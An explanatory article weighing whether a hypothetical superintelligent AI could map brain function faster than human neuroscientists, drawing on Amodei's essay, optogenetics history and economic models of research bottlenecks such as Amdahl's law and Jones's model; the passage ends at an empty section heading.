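# Could a Superintelligent AI Map Brain Function Faster Than Human Neuroscientists?

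## What a map of brain function is, and what would count as faster

Brain mapping is the branch of neuroscience that tries to establish which parts of the brain are involved in which mental and bodily functions, such as seeing movement or forming a sentence. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca and Karl Wernicke inferred where the brain handles language by studying patients who had lost some of it. Scientists have now spent more than 150 years on the task, according to *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 4,325 stimulation sites, and it is still far from complete. Some writers expect that a superintelligent AI, a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human experts in nearly every intellectual task, would finish much of the remaining work in a few years. Others doubt it, for reasons that depend partly on what they mean by "map" and "faster".

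### Neurons, synapses and regions

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. Each receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal through another branching fibre called the axon. The signal is usually a brief electrical pulse, or spike. A synapse is the specialised contact where one neuron passes its signal to the next. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes the signalling network as a relay from the senses to the muscles, in which many neurons have thousands of partners, some of them far away. A brain region is a much larger area that anatomists distinguish from its neighbours by its position, cell types or connections. The cerebral cortex (the folded outer sheet) and the cerebellum (the dense structure at the back of the head) are regions at the largest scale, and anatomists divide both much further.

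Most of the work on complete maps concerns a handful of animals whose nervous systems differ so much in size that a method suited to one may be unworkable for another. The figures below come from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to copy brains in software.

| Animal | Neurons | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | about 0.002 mm³ (the whole animal) |
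| Adult fruit fly | 130,000 to 140,000 | about 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse | 63 to 70 million | 420 to 460 mm³ |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200,000 mm³ |

The count of neurons in the human brain is uncertain. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) re-examined the study behind the usual figure. It used four brains, all from men between 50 and 71, and found a mean of 86.1 billion neurons with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. For so small a sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and found a mean of 67.3 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the gap. This uncertainty gives some idea of how rough the basic facts about the human brain still are, though the argument about speed does not depend on whether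 the true number is 70 or 90 billion.

### Four kinds of map

"A map of the brain" can mean at least four things: regions matched to functions, wiring, recorded activity, or the effects of perturbations. A claim about how fast one kind of map could grow may not hold for the others.

Most people picture a map of brain function as a drawing of the brain with each region labelled by what it does. Much of the evidence for such maps comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). A volunteer does a task while lying still in a scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons after a delay. The resulting picture is blurred in space and time. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, even a fine scan with points of one cubic millimetre pools tens of thousands of neurons at each point, and the blood signal takes around ten seconds to rise and fall, long enough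 for a listener to hear more than twenty words. The scan also shows only a correlation between activity and the task, so an area may be active without contributing anything the task needs. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, a 2023 review, calls this weakness the "causality gap".

Lesion studies partly close that gap. Researchers outline the damage in each patient's brain and look for places where damage goes together with a particular impairment. According to *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023), the method's advantage is that it can identify regions that are necessary for a function and not just involved in it. *Methods matter*, a 2018 primer for researchers who study human patients, describes the classic form of this inference, the double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs function A and spares B, while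 damage to a different area impairs B and spares A. A single dissociation is weaker evidence, since A might be the harder task and the first to suffer from any injury.

Even a good lesion study leaves much open. Destroying an area that speech needs will harm speech, but damage elsewhere may harm it too. Strokes and tumours also vary in shape and extent, and experimenters can't choose where they occur. High-resolution scans of the brains of Broca's own patients later showed that the damage was larger and nearer the midline than he had described.

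A wiring map, or connectome, lists the neurons of a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair, and image the slices with an electron microscope. In a variant, they image the top of a block of tissue, shave that layer off, and repeat. Software then follows each fibre from layer to layer, and people proofread the result, repairing places where the software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. Complete connectomes exist for the worm and the fly. The largest dense reconstructions of mouse and human brain tissue that Zanichelli and colleagues list cover about a cubic millimetre each.

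Jain and Lichtman, who both make such maps, acknowledge that the images leave out a great deal. Most of the brain's many chemical messengers and receptors are invisible in a purely anatomical reconstruction, and substances such as dopamine can change how a whole circuit behaves without visibly changing its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a direct test in the worm, in which Randi and co-workers used light to activate single neurons in the head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of cells. The flow often differed from what the wiring suggested, because some signals travel outside the synapses. So the wiring diagram does not by itself predict which cell will influence which, even for an animal with 300 neurons whose wiring biologists first published in 1986.

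Activity maps come from living brains. Electrodes on thin silicon probes detect individual spikes to the millisecond, but only from the hundreds or few thousand neurons near the probes. Calcium imaging records far more cells. Researchers give neurons a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell fires, and film the glow through a window in the skull. One group has recorded up to a million neurons in the mouse cortex this way, but at two frames a second, which is too slow to separate spikes. Because tissue scatters light, the method also can't image single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres in a mouse brain. By September 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Adding the gene is not an option in people, so surgeons have used probes instead, recording up to about a hundred neurons from one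 probe for ten to twenty minutes during an operation.

Some weaknesses of these maps would remain even with more recording. Two neurons may fire together because one drives the other or because a third drives both, and quite different circuits can produce the same pattern of activity. To find out whether one neuron influences another, an experimenter has to stimulate the first and observe the second.

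Perturbation maps show what changes when researchers alter the activity of particular neurons or disable a gene. In optogenetics, researchers insert a gene that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, then use light to switch them on or off. In chemogenetics, they insert a receptor that responds to a particular drug, and the drug changes the cells' activity for hours or days. They can also disable a gene and look for changes in behaviour. In a study summarised by Zanichelli and colleagues, Cowley and co-workers silenced 23 types of visual neuron in male fruit flies, one type at a time, and recorded 459 courting pairs to learn how each type affected the male's movement and song. A model they fitted to the results implied that the types work in combination, rather than each doing a separate job.

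Most perturbation studies, old and new, share that one-at-a-time design, which *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) calls single-element perturbation analysis. If either of two circuits can do a job, silencing one leaves the behaviour intact, so neither appears to be involved. Testing pairs would catch this, but *n* neurons form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 44,850 for the worm and about 2.5 quadrillion for a mouse with 70 million neurons. The method hardly applies to humans, because optogenetics is not available and magnetic pulses through the skull act on large populations of cells at once. Causal evidence about people therefore still depends heavily on the damage that disease happens to cause.

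Here, a functional map means an account of which regions, cells or circuits take part in which functions. It draws on all four kinds of evidence, but must rely mainly on perturbation to establish what a part is for.

### The hypothetical AI

A superintelligent AI does not exist, so its abilities have to come from a definition. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, gives an unusually explicit one. Amodei is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and used to build probes for recording small groups of neurons. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and telling laboratory staff what to try next, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each thinking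 and acting at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, separately or as a team.

The AI has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Amodei asks readers to picture a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments, and he thinks people often mistakenly imagine a tool that only analyses other people's data. He accepts that physical limits still apply to the AI. Cells take time to grow and animals take time to learn, so a copy of the AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person may spend most of its time waiting for them.

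Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* reported in January 2026 that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems and that some very strong engineers were handing over almost all their coding to them. As of December 2026, models have proved several famous mathematical conjectures, but no system outperforms the best people in nearly every kind of intellectual work.

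### Three questions about speed

We can ask whether such an AI would speed up brain mapping at all, whether it would do so by a large factor, and whether it would finish the map. People often fail to separate these questions, and those who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

It is easy to conclude that a superintelligent AI would be at least somewhat faster. Neural networks already do most of the tracing in wiring maps, and millions of better experts would very likely speed up the field. But human neuroscientists in 2026 also work with AI tools, so the fair comparison is between a superintelligent AI and a present-day laboratory using all its software.

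The time experiments take limits how much an AI could speed up research. Suppose a study takes ten months, four for design and analysis and six for breeding, training and testing mice. If an AI did the design and analysis in an afternoon, the work with mice would still take six months. The study would be about 1.7 times faster, even though the AI's thinking was hundreds of times faster. To do much better, the AI would have to find a quicker experiment or a way to do without one. It could also run fifty studies at once, which would multiply the results without shortening any single study. How much this helps depends on the number of serial steps, which are steps that cannot begin until an earlier one has ended.

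Whether the AI would finish depends on what counts as a finished map. The standard could be as low as a label on every region. Jain and Lichtman propose a higher one, in which understanding a circuit includes being able to simulate its activity and predict what would happen if particular neurons were silenced. Whole brain emulation is stricter still, because the model must produce the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. Even a tenfold speedup would leave a century of work if the task would take human scientists a thousand years.

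There are three positions in this debate. Some people, including Amodei, expect a large acceleration. They argue that progress comes mostly from a few inventive discoveries, so a vast supply of talent could fit many decades of neuroscience into five or ten years. Others think that experiments limit the speed, because the pace depends on work with animals, microscopes and human volunteers, and better thinking can change it only slowly. A third group doubts the target itself. They argue that functions belong to networks spread across the brain, so a map with one function per region would be wrong however quickly anyone drew it. *A framework for focal and connectomic mapping of transiently disrupted brain function* (2023) lists this spread of functions across networks as one of the two main obstacles to progress.

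## The case for a large acceleration

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, makes the fullest case for a large acceleration. His argument depends more on how biology advances than on how quickly an AI would think. He believes that a few new tools drive most of the progress in biology, and that a shortage of people who can invent them holds it back.

### From a few tools to a tenfold rate

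Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries together account for more than half of the field's progress. Most of them are ways to measure living things precisely or to change them at will. His examples include CRISPR, a technique for editing chosen genes. From neuroscience, he names optogenetics and two methods for seeing fine structure. CLARITY makes brain tissue transparent, and expansion microscopy swells it so that an ordinary microscope can show smaller details.

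He gives no data for these figures, but Bickle, a philosopher who studies neuroscience, had already come to a similar view. *Revolutions in Neuroscience* (Bickle, 2016) lists four revolutions in the field over the previous sixty years and traces each to a new tool rather than a new theory. The tools were electrodes fine enough to record a single neuron, methods for disabling chosen genes in mammals, brain scanners and optogenetics. Bickle picked the four himself, so the list can't prove that revolutions in neuroscience generally come from new tools. Still, it is hard to think of a theory that changed neuroscientists' daily work as much as brain scanners did.

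Amodei thinks that talent limits the supply of new tools. A tiny number of researchers make the big discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. And many successful projects began as cheap afterthoughts, or went for years without support from other scientists, so large budgets can't have been the main reason they succeeded.

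He adds that most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams could work on different ones at the same time. He suspects that hundreds could be made by someone clever enough to see the right connection. He guesses that powerful AI would raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He expects the same of neuroscience, for the same reasons.

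Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although that hundredfold rate is no faster. His reason is that experiments take a certain time, and researchers have to repeat and improve them a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce. The wait for the first results is therefore hard to shorten, though an enormous number could follow. Suppose a new tool needs four rounds of work with mice, each lasting six months. No number of AI copies could deliver it within a year, but over ten years a great many such tools could go through their four rounds side by side.

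Amodei rejects two more extreme predictions, one of which is that a superintelligent AI would transform the world within days. He argues that it would still have to build hardware and wait for experiments, and that human laws and the laws of physics would constrain it. He adds that some data do not exist yet and some systems are too chaotic to predict. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this would also run into limits that intelligence can't remove.

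The opposite prediction is that data and social obstacles already limit the pace of research, so better thinking would add very little. Amodei finds this just as implausible, because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would make much faster progress, particularly if they could run experiments. The obstacles may also be temporary. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, or design the instrument that collects the missing data. Much of his case depends on this reply, which works only if the AI can quickly invent tools to get around slow experiments.

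### Was ingenuity what optogenetics lacked?

Optogenetics is a good test because Amodei names it and because its inventors' 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine prompted several accounts of how they did it. The dates below come mainly from Torres-Fernández's *Premio Nobel de Fisiología o Medicina 2026* (2026) and Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026). Ion channels are pores in a cell's membrane that let charged atoms through, and neurons use them to produce electrical signals.

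| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1971 | Dieter Oesterhelt and Walther Stoeckenius describe a light-sensitive protein, bacteriorhodopsin, in a salt-loving microbe |
| 1984 | Foster and co-workers show that the alga *Chlamydomonas* senses light with a similar protein |
| Early 1990s | Peter Hegemann proposes that the alga's light sensor is itself an ion channel |
| 1995 | Georg Nagel puts the bacteriorhodopsin gene into frog eggs, which then respond to light |
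| 2002–2003 | Hegemann and Nagel identify two channels that open in light |
| 2005 | Karl Deisseroth's team uses one of them to make rat neurons fire |
| 2007 | The method works in the brains of living mice |

Parts of this history fit Amodei's argument well. *Two Decades of Optogenetic Tools* (Duan, Zhu and Gao, 2025) points out that the biologist Francis Crick described the need for such a method in 1979. By then microbiologists had known of bacteriorhodopsin for eight years. *And Then There Was Light*, a review of light-based brain stimulation, calls it surprising in hindsight that neuroscientists took so long to use such proteins. They might at least have learned to silence neurons earlier, since Hegemann's 1984 doctoral thesis was about a light-driven pump from the same family as the proteins that researchers later used for silencing. However, putting a foreign gene into an animal's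 neurons was much harder in the 1980s.

Disbelief also caused delays. Beck wrote in *Single-Celled Organisms Shed Light on Neurobiology* that other scientists refused to believe Oesterhelt's discovery for three years. Deisseroth wrote in *From microbial membrane proteins to the mysteries of emotion* that the technology needed people from widely separate fields to come together. An AI that already knew those fields would not have to wait for specialists to meet.

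Some of the same inventors also succeeded more than once. Deisseroth's group later created CLARITY, and Edward Boyden, first author of the 2005 paper on neurons, later led the team that developed expansion microscopy. Repeated success may reflect money, equipment and good students as well as skill. But expansion microscopy is probably Amodei's best example. Its key ingredient is a swelling gel much like the absorbent that manufacturers had used in disposable nappies for decades before anyone thought of using such a gel to enlarge brain tissue.

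The search for the light-gated channel fits his argument less well. *诺贝尔委员会详解为何今年拿奖的是光遗传学* (Hu, 2026), a Chinese news report on the prize, gives two reasons why Hegemann needed about ten years to confirm his idea. Other scientists doubted him because none of the many ion channels they knew responded to light by itself. The protein was also so fragile that he could hardly study it once he had isolated it. A more open-minded colleague could have helped with the doubts. But the answer depended on two new DNA sequences that nobody could have worked out by thinking. It came only when a member of Hegemann's team found them in a gene library and Nagel put them into frog eggs.

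Once the channel was available, many people saw how to use it. Hegemann and Nagel themselves suggested in 2003 that it could serve as a tool. According to Duan and colleagues, five laboratories got it working in nerve cells or living animals, including worms and blind mice, in 2005 and 2006. Deisseroth had tried many other proteins before he heard of this one, so his success seems to have come more from searching than from sudden insight. A superintelligent AI might have saved a year or two at this stage.

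An AI seeking a way to control neurons would also have had to know where to look. The people who worked out how algae swim towards light were not trying to build a tool for neuroscience, and Torres-Fernández treats the prize as a vindication of curiosity-driven research. Hegemann and Nagel later wrote that they had not expected the work to interest readers of a medical journal. The AI would have had to spend laboratory time on algae and on many other organisms that proved no use. Millions of copies could easily think about all of them, but a person or robot would still have to do the bench work for each project.

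So a shortage of ingenuity held up some steps in this history, and a missing molecule held up others. Deisseroth's experiment on rat neurons came 34 years after the discovery of bacteriorhodopsin. At ten times the speed, the five steps after that discovery would have come about eight months apart. That seems possible for steps that only combined known parts, but optimistic for the search for the channel. Amodei does not need every tool to arrive ten times sooner, since he relies on many arriving in parallel. But most of the tools that arrive within five to ten years would have to be made from parts that somebody already has, as expansion microscopy was, and nobody knows how many such tools are left to find.

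### What Amodei expects for neuroscience

Amodei expects AI to speed up neuroscience in four ways. It would help researchers find new drugs and the genes behind mental illness. It would improve tools for recording and controlling individual neurons, such as optogenetics, probes and molecular ticker tapes, a proposed method for reading the firing patterns of many neurons from records stored in molecules. It would bring ideas from AI into computational neuroscience, including methods for working out how artificial networks compute. It would also improve behavioural treatments, for instance through an AI coach.

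These routes lead more to treatments than to a map. Amodei mainly predicts that they would cure or prevent most mental illness in five to ten years, which he thinks would otherwise take about a century. A drug can work before anyone knows which circuits it acts on, so many of his medical predictions could come true while the functional map still had many gaps. Only the better recording tools and the computational work would add much to the map directly.

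Amodei thinks mind uploading, which means capturing the pattern and dynamics of a person's brain and running them in software, is almost certainly possible in principle. But he expects technological and social obstacles, which he does not specify, to keep it outside the five to ten years even with powerful AI. Uploading would require a working copy of an entire human brain, so his forecast does not include whole brain emulation, the strictest standard for a finished map.

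### Faster minds and more research effort

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are best known for warning that superintelligence could end humanity. On their web page *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they compare computer chips with neurons to illustrate how much faster an AI could think. A transistor can switch about a billion times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If doing the work of one spike took 1,000 transistor operations in a row, the chip would still be 1,000,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 100) = 10,000 times faster. They present this as what physics allows, not as a forecast, and the calculation leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They add that such AIs would never need sleep and could copy themselves and trade experiences.

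Amodei's AI runs at ten to a hundred times human speed, so the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe would be at least a hundred times faster than that. The extra speed alone would do little for brain mapping, because work with mice would take as long as before. Extra copies of the AI could do more, because each could run a different project if it had a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to think better, which matters more here because replacing a slow experiment with a quick one takes a better idea.

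*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, bases its case on the amount of research being done. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The paper estimates that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year AI companies can run models of a given quality about ten times more efficiently and have about 2.5 times as much hardware. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total would therefore rise rapidly.

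The paper estimates how much that would help using an economic model of how research effort turns into new ideas. In the model, making a century of progress in a decade requires total effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. Effort must grow much more than tenfold because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Even if AI effort grew only fivefold a year, it would rise about ten-million-fold in the decade, enough in the model for more than 300 years of progress. The paper also gives roughly even odds that AI would improve itself faster and faster, though Amodei expects this effect to be smaller than people imagine.

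Applying this model to Amodei's AI gives a smaller result. A million copies working at ten to a hundred times human speed would do the work of 10 to 100 million people. The paper puts the world's researchers at about ten million, so the copies would multiply total effort by between two and eleven. To reach 600 across all of science, they would need to be much better than human researchers, as Amodei assumes, or keep growing in number. If they all worked in a single field of, for example, 100,000 people, they would raise effort there between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. The speed of brain mapping would therefore depend partly on how many copies were assigned to it.

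The weak point in Forethought's calculation is its treatment of experiments. The model counts only thinking, so Forethought allows for laboratory work by rounding the requirement up to 1,000-fold and multiplying it by ten. The result, 10,000-fold, is still far below ten million, but the factor of ten is an assumption. If a field cannot advance without a six-month experiment, extra thinking will not replace it. Forethought argues that AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into choosing the rest, while robots and new investment could let more experiments run at once.

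The predicted century of progress is also an average across all technology, so it could come from mathematics, computer science and similar fields even if medicine made no progress. The paper predicts smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive. It forecasts more progress than Amodei does for science as a whole, but less for neuroscience.

### Mineault's route through atlases and digital twins

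Patrick Mineault, a computational neuroscientist at the Amaranth Foundation in New York, complains that Amodei's essay sets lofty goals without explaining how to reach them. *Building AI Neuroscience* (Mineault, 2026), published in June, tries to supply a plan. He argues that AI agents do well at code and mathematics because they can test ideas there quickly and cheaply. Experiments on brains are expensive, and it is not unusual for a young researcher to spend a decade on one project. Mineault therefore wants to move as much of the work as possible from laboratories to computers.

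The plan begins with atlases, which Mineault defines as datasets broad and rich enough to answer many questions their makers never thought of. His examples include FlyWire, a map of the fruit fly's wiring, and the Allen Brain Cell Atlas, which records which genes are active in different brain cells. The next step is to build digital twins, models fitted to a particular brain or brain area so that an AI can try out experiments in software. SynBioBeta's *Digital Twins of Mouse Brains Could Rewrite Neuroscience* (2025) describes one that Stanford researchers and their collaborators built of the mouse visual cortex, using recordings from mice that watched action films. Finally, researchers would test hypotheses on real subjects.

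This partly solves the problem of delay. Normally a new question needs a new experiment. With an atlas, researchers do the slow measurement once, and an AI can then use the same data to investigate thousands of questions. The gain would be largest for questions that the data can settle. It would be smaller for questions about cause, because neither a wiring diagram nor a list of active genes shows what happens when researchers silence a cell. For those questions, the AI would still have to wait for experiments on real brains.

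Atlases also take a lot of organised human work. Mineault expects AI neuroscientists to need specialised data and software beyond what a single laboratory can build, and he wants experimenters and modellers to plan each atlas together. The Transmitter's *AI in neuroscience*, a collection of essays from a neuroscience news site, says that the first large AI models of the brain exist because some areas of the field did the slow work of agreeing on data standards, and warns that AI cannot do that work for the other areas. A superintelligent AI could perhaps draft excellent standards in a minute, but laboratories would still have to adopt them.

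## The case that experiments limit the speed

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording thinks AI may be taking over the work that needs only thought, but he expects its effects to be bounded because thought alone can't build a car or run a drug trial. Kording and Marinescu (2025) turned this idea into an economic model in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. Their central claim is that thought and physical work are complements, so adding more of one helps less and less unless the other grows too. For example, a laboratory with one microscope can benefit from planning its use better, but before long the microscope is busy all day with the best possible work, and better planning can't improve its use any further.

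### Intelligence saturation

Kording illustrated the point to Penn Today, his university's news site, with a pile of books. A cleverer person could probably restack them on a table faster, but human hands need some minimum time to do it. He and Marinescu, a labour economist, call this levelling off "intelligence saturation". They express it with a standard equation for output that needs two inputs:

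Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, P is physical work and I is intellectual work. The weight τ, between 0 and 1, sets how much physical work matters, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, output can never exceed τ^(1/ρ) × P, however large I becomes. For example, if τ = 0.5, ρ = −1 and P stays at 1, raising I from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to 1.82. Raising I to 100 gives 1.98, and no increase in I can raise output above 2. If ρ is positive, output has no ceiling.

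So the conclusion depends on ρ, which Kording and Marinescu did not measure for research. They borrowed a value from estimates of how easily machines and workers replace each other in manufacturing. Kording's essay *Intelligence saturation* lists the ease of replacement under the heading "The Key Parameter Nobody's Measuring".

If intelligence and physical work are complements, physical work should soon become the scarce input. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of using AI for a given task halves about every six months, which would make it a million times cheaper in ten years. Industrial robot prices have fallen much more slowly, from an average of more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025.

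Kording and Marinescu have weaker evidence that returns to intelligence level off. They cite a long-running study of gifted children that rejected two future Nobel prize winners because their IQs were too low. The study compared clever people with slightly cleverer ones, so it has little bearing on an AI far beyond both. They also cite a US survey from late 2024 in which users of generative AI reported saving 5.4 per cent of their working time, but the chatbots of 2024 could not carry out a project alone. Finally, they cite findings that research productivity falls by 8 to 10 per cent a year. Scarce equipment could cause that, but so could ideas becoming harder to find, which Forethought's model already allows for. The argument that returns level off therefore rests mainly on the fact that experiments need physical things.

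### How much faster one project could go

Engineers use a simple rule, Amdahl's law, to work out how much a computer gains when only part of its work gets faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same rule to people working with AI agents. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a fraction f of it go s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − f, and the faster part now takes f/s. The whole project therefore goes

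1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. If f = 0.8 and s = 100, the new duration is 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208, so the project goes 4.8 times faster. Even if the AI thought infinitely fast, the remaining fifth would hold the gain to 5.

| Share of time that AI can speed up (f) | Gain if s = 10 | Gain if s = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
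| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A hundredfold speedup of the thinking is a reasonable value to try. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) gives roughly that figure for research tasks that are mainly cognitive. Faster thinking than that adds little, since even an AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person, as Yudkowsky and Soares consider possible, would speed up the 80 per cent project by a factor of just under 5.

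The tenfold speedup Amodei predicts is possible only if no more than a tenth of the original time is irreducible. If the rest of the work goes 100 times faster (s = 100), the limit is about 9 per cent. In a ten-month mouse study with six months of animal work, the animal work takes 60 per cent of the time, which is far above that limit.

Administration and training also slow research. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists legal agreements between universities, approvals for access to protected genetic data, hiring, visas, peer review and the years it takes to train a scientist. Some of these delays would disappear, since a copy of a trained AI would not need a visa or years of training. The wait for approvals would remain for as long as people wanted to make those decisions themselves.

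### Jones's model of AI in research

A laboratory can sometimes get past a slow step by spending money, for example on a second microscope. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, includes this possibility in a more general model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The paper opens with a passage from Amodei's essay about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more we get from being cleverer. Jones argues that these returns depend, in any field, on three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI can do (γ), how productive it is at them (M), and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest (θ).

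The model treats AI as one kind of research machine among others. It assumes that a laboratory divides its budget as well as possible between machines and people, and gives the rate of progress as

growth of Z = ζ Z^(φ−1) D / [γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Z is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as the completeness of a brain map. D is the budget, μ the price of machine time, w the researchers' wage and H their productivity. ζ only sets the scale, while φ allows for progress becoming easier or harder as more of the work is done. The expression in square brackets adds the cost of the machines' tasks to the cost of the people's tasks. As the machines get better, M grows and the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second term stays the same and limits how fast research can progress.

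θ is always negative in this model, and a lower value means stronger bottlenecks. In an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, Ahmadpoor and Jones found negative values everywhere and a median of about −1. They worked this out from differences between the people in research teams, so it is only indirect evidence about machines, and a median need not hold for neuroscience.

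At θ = −1, Jones's ceiling on the gain is the square of Amdahl's. If machines took over a third of the budget and became infinitely productive, Amdahl's law would limit the gain to a factor of 1.5. In Jones's model, the laboratory also moves the money it saves to the slow tasks, which then get 1.5 times as much, so the total gain is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If AI made 80 per cent of the budget go 100 times further, the gain would be 4.8 under Amdahl's law and 12.8 in Jones's model, where the ceiling is 25.

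This helps brain mapping where more money can speed up the work. Ten electron microscopes image a block of tissue in about a tenth of the time one takes. But more money can't make a mouse mature faster, so Amdahl's lower ceiling applies to that part of the work.

AI could also take over tasks that people do now, and Jones finds that this matters more than how clever the AI is. He starts from a field where machines do half the tasks and take a third of the budget, with θ = −1. If AI took over a quarter of the researchers' tasks and became infinitely good at them, progress would be at most 4 times faster. A tenfold gain becomes possible only when AI has taken over about half of the researchers' tasks, and at 90 per cent the maximum gain is 225 times.

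These maximums assume that every machine in the laboratory, including microscopes and centrifuges, becomes infinitely productive. In another calculation, Jones assumes that AI improves only half of the tasks done by machines and takes over none of those done by researchers. Infinite intelligence then raises the rate of progress by just 44 per cent.

Jones applies the result to the millions of fast-thinking AI geniuses that Amodei envisions. He concludes that they would not produce a tenfold acceleration if more than half of researchers' tasks can't be done on a computer. Amodei could answer that his AI is also meant to operate robots and direct laboratory staff. But in Jones's model, work that staff do under AI direction is still human labour, so this answer holds only if robots can do most of the bench work.

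Jones offers a simple check on whether bottlenecks are strong. Computers do arithmetic vastly faster than people, and economists use them constantly, but economics has not advanced nearly that fast. He also cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which made one step of drug design enormously faster without speeding up the whole process very much. Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares research to a corridor of closed doors. AI can now label many of the doors with a promising protein or material, but the label is often only the start of the research.

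### More experiments, and better ones

Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes. It does not cover how many projects can run at once, which matters because a brain map consists of a great many separate findings. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions a counterpart, Gustafson's law, in which extra workers do more in the same time instead of finishing the same job sooner. If each project went 4.8 times faster and twenty times as many could run together, the field would produce 96 times as many results a year. It would also need far more animals, equipment and space.

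Automated laboratories already run cycles of hypothesis and experiment on simple organisms. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes a system called Genesis, whose designers aim to control 1,000 tiny bioreactors and complete 1,000 cycles a day. Earlier, similar work improved a model of yeast metabolism. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have connected an AI model to a robotic laboratory, where it designs experiments and refines them based on the results. Yeast cells multiply in a few hours and live in a drop of liquid, but a mouse that has to learn a task needs a cage, months of growth and repeated training. A thousand cycles a day is therefore not a realistic target for mouse research.

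Robots can shorten the physical steps too. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* cites reports of possible 10-fold to 100-fold speedups from automated laboratories, particularly in chemistry and materials science. In the 80 per cent project, if robots made the remaining fifth of the work ten times faster, the overall speedup would rise from 4.8-fold to about 36-fold. If they could speed up only half of that fifth, because the other half was spent waiting for animals to grow and learn, the overall speedup would be 8.5-fold.

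A cleverer scientist may also need fewer experiments. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) presents a program that keeps a set of rival hypotheses and chooses the experiment most likely to tell them apart. On three benchmarks, it found the underlying mechanism more often than earlier methods did, and with fewer queries. If 1,000 explanations of a circuit were equally likely, testing them one at a time would take about 500 experiments on average. An ideal yes-or-no experiment rules out half of the remaining explanations, so ten in a row would be enough. Five would be too few even for a perfect reasoner, because five yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 32 possibilities. Each experiment also has to wait for the result of the last, so ten rounds of six months would take five years. Running several at once would take less time but use more animals.

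A million copies of one AI also wouldn't necessarily produce a million different ideas. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports an experiment in which 12 leading models from four companies suggested hypotheses in two natural sciences and converged on similar ideas. A superintelligent AI might avoid this, but the result is a reason not to count copies as independent scientists.

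### Why mathematics moved first

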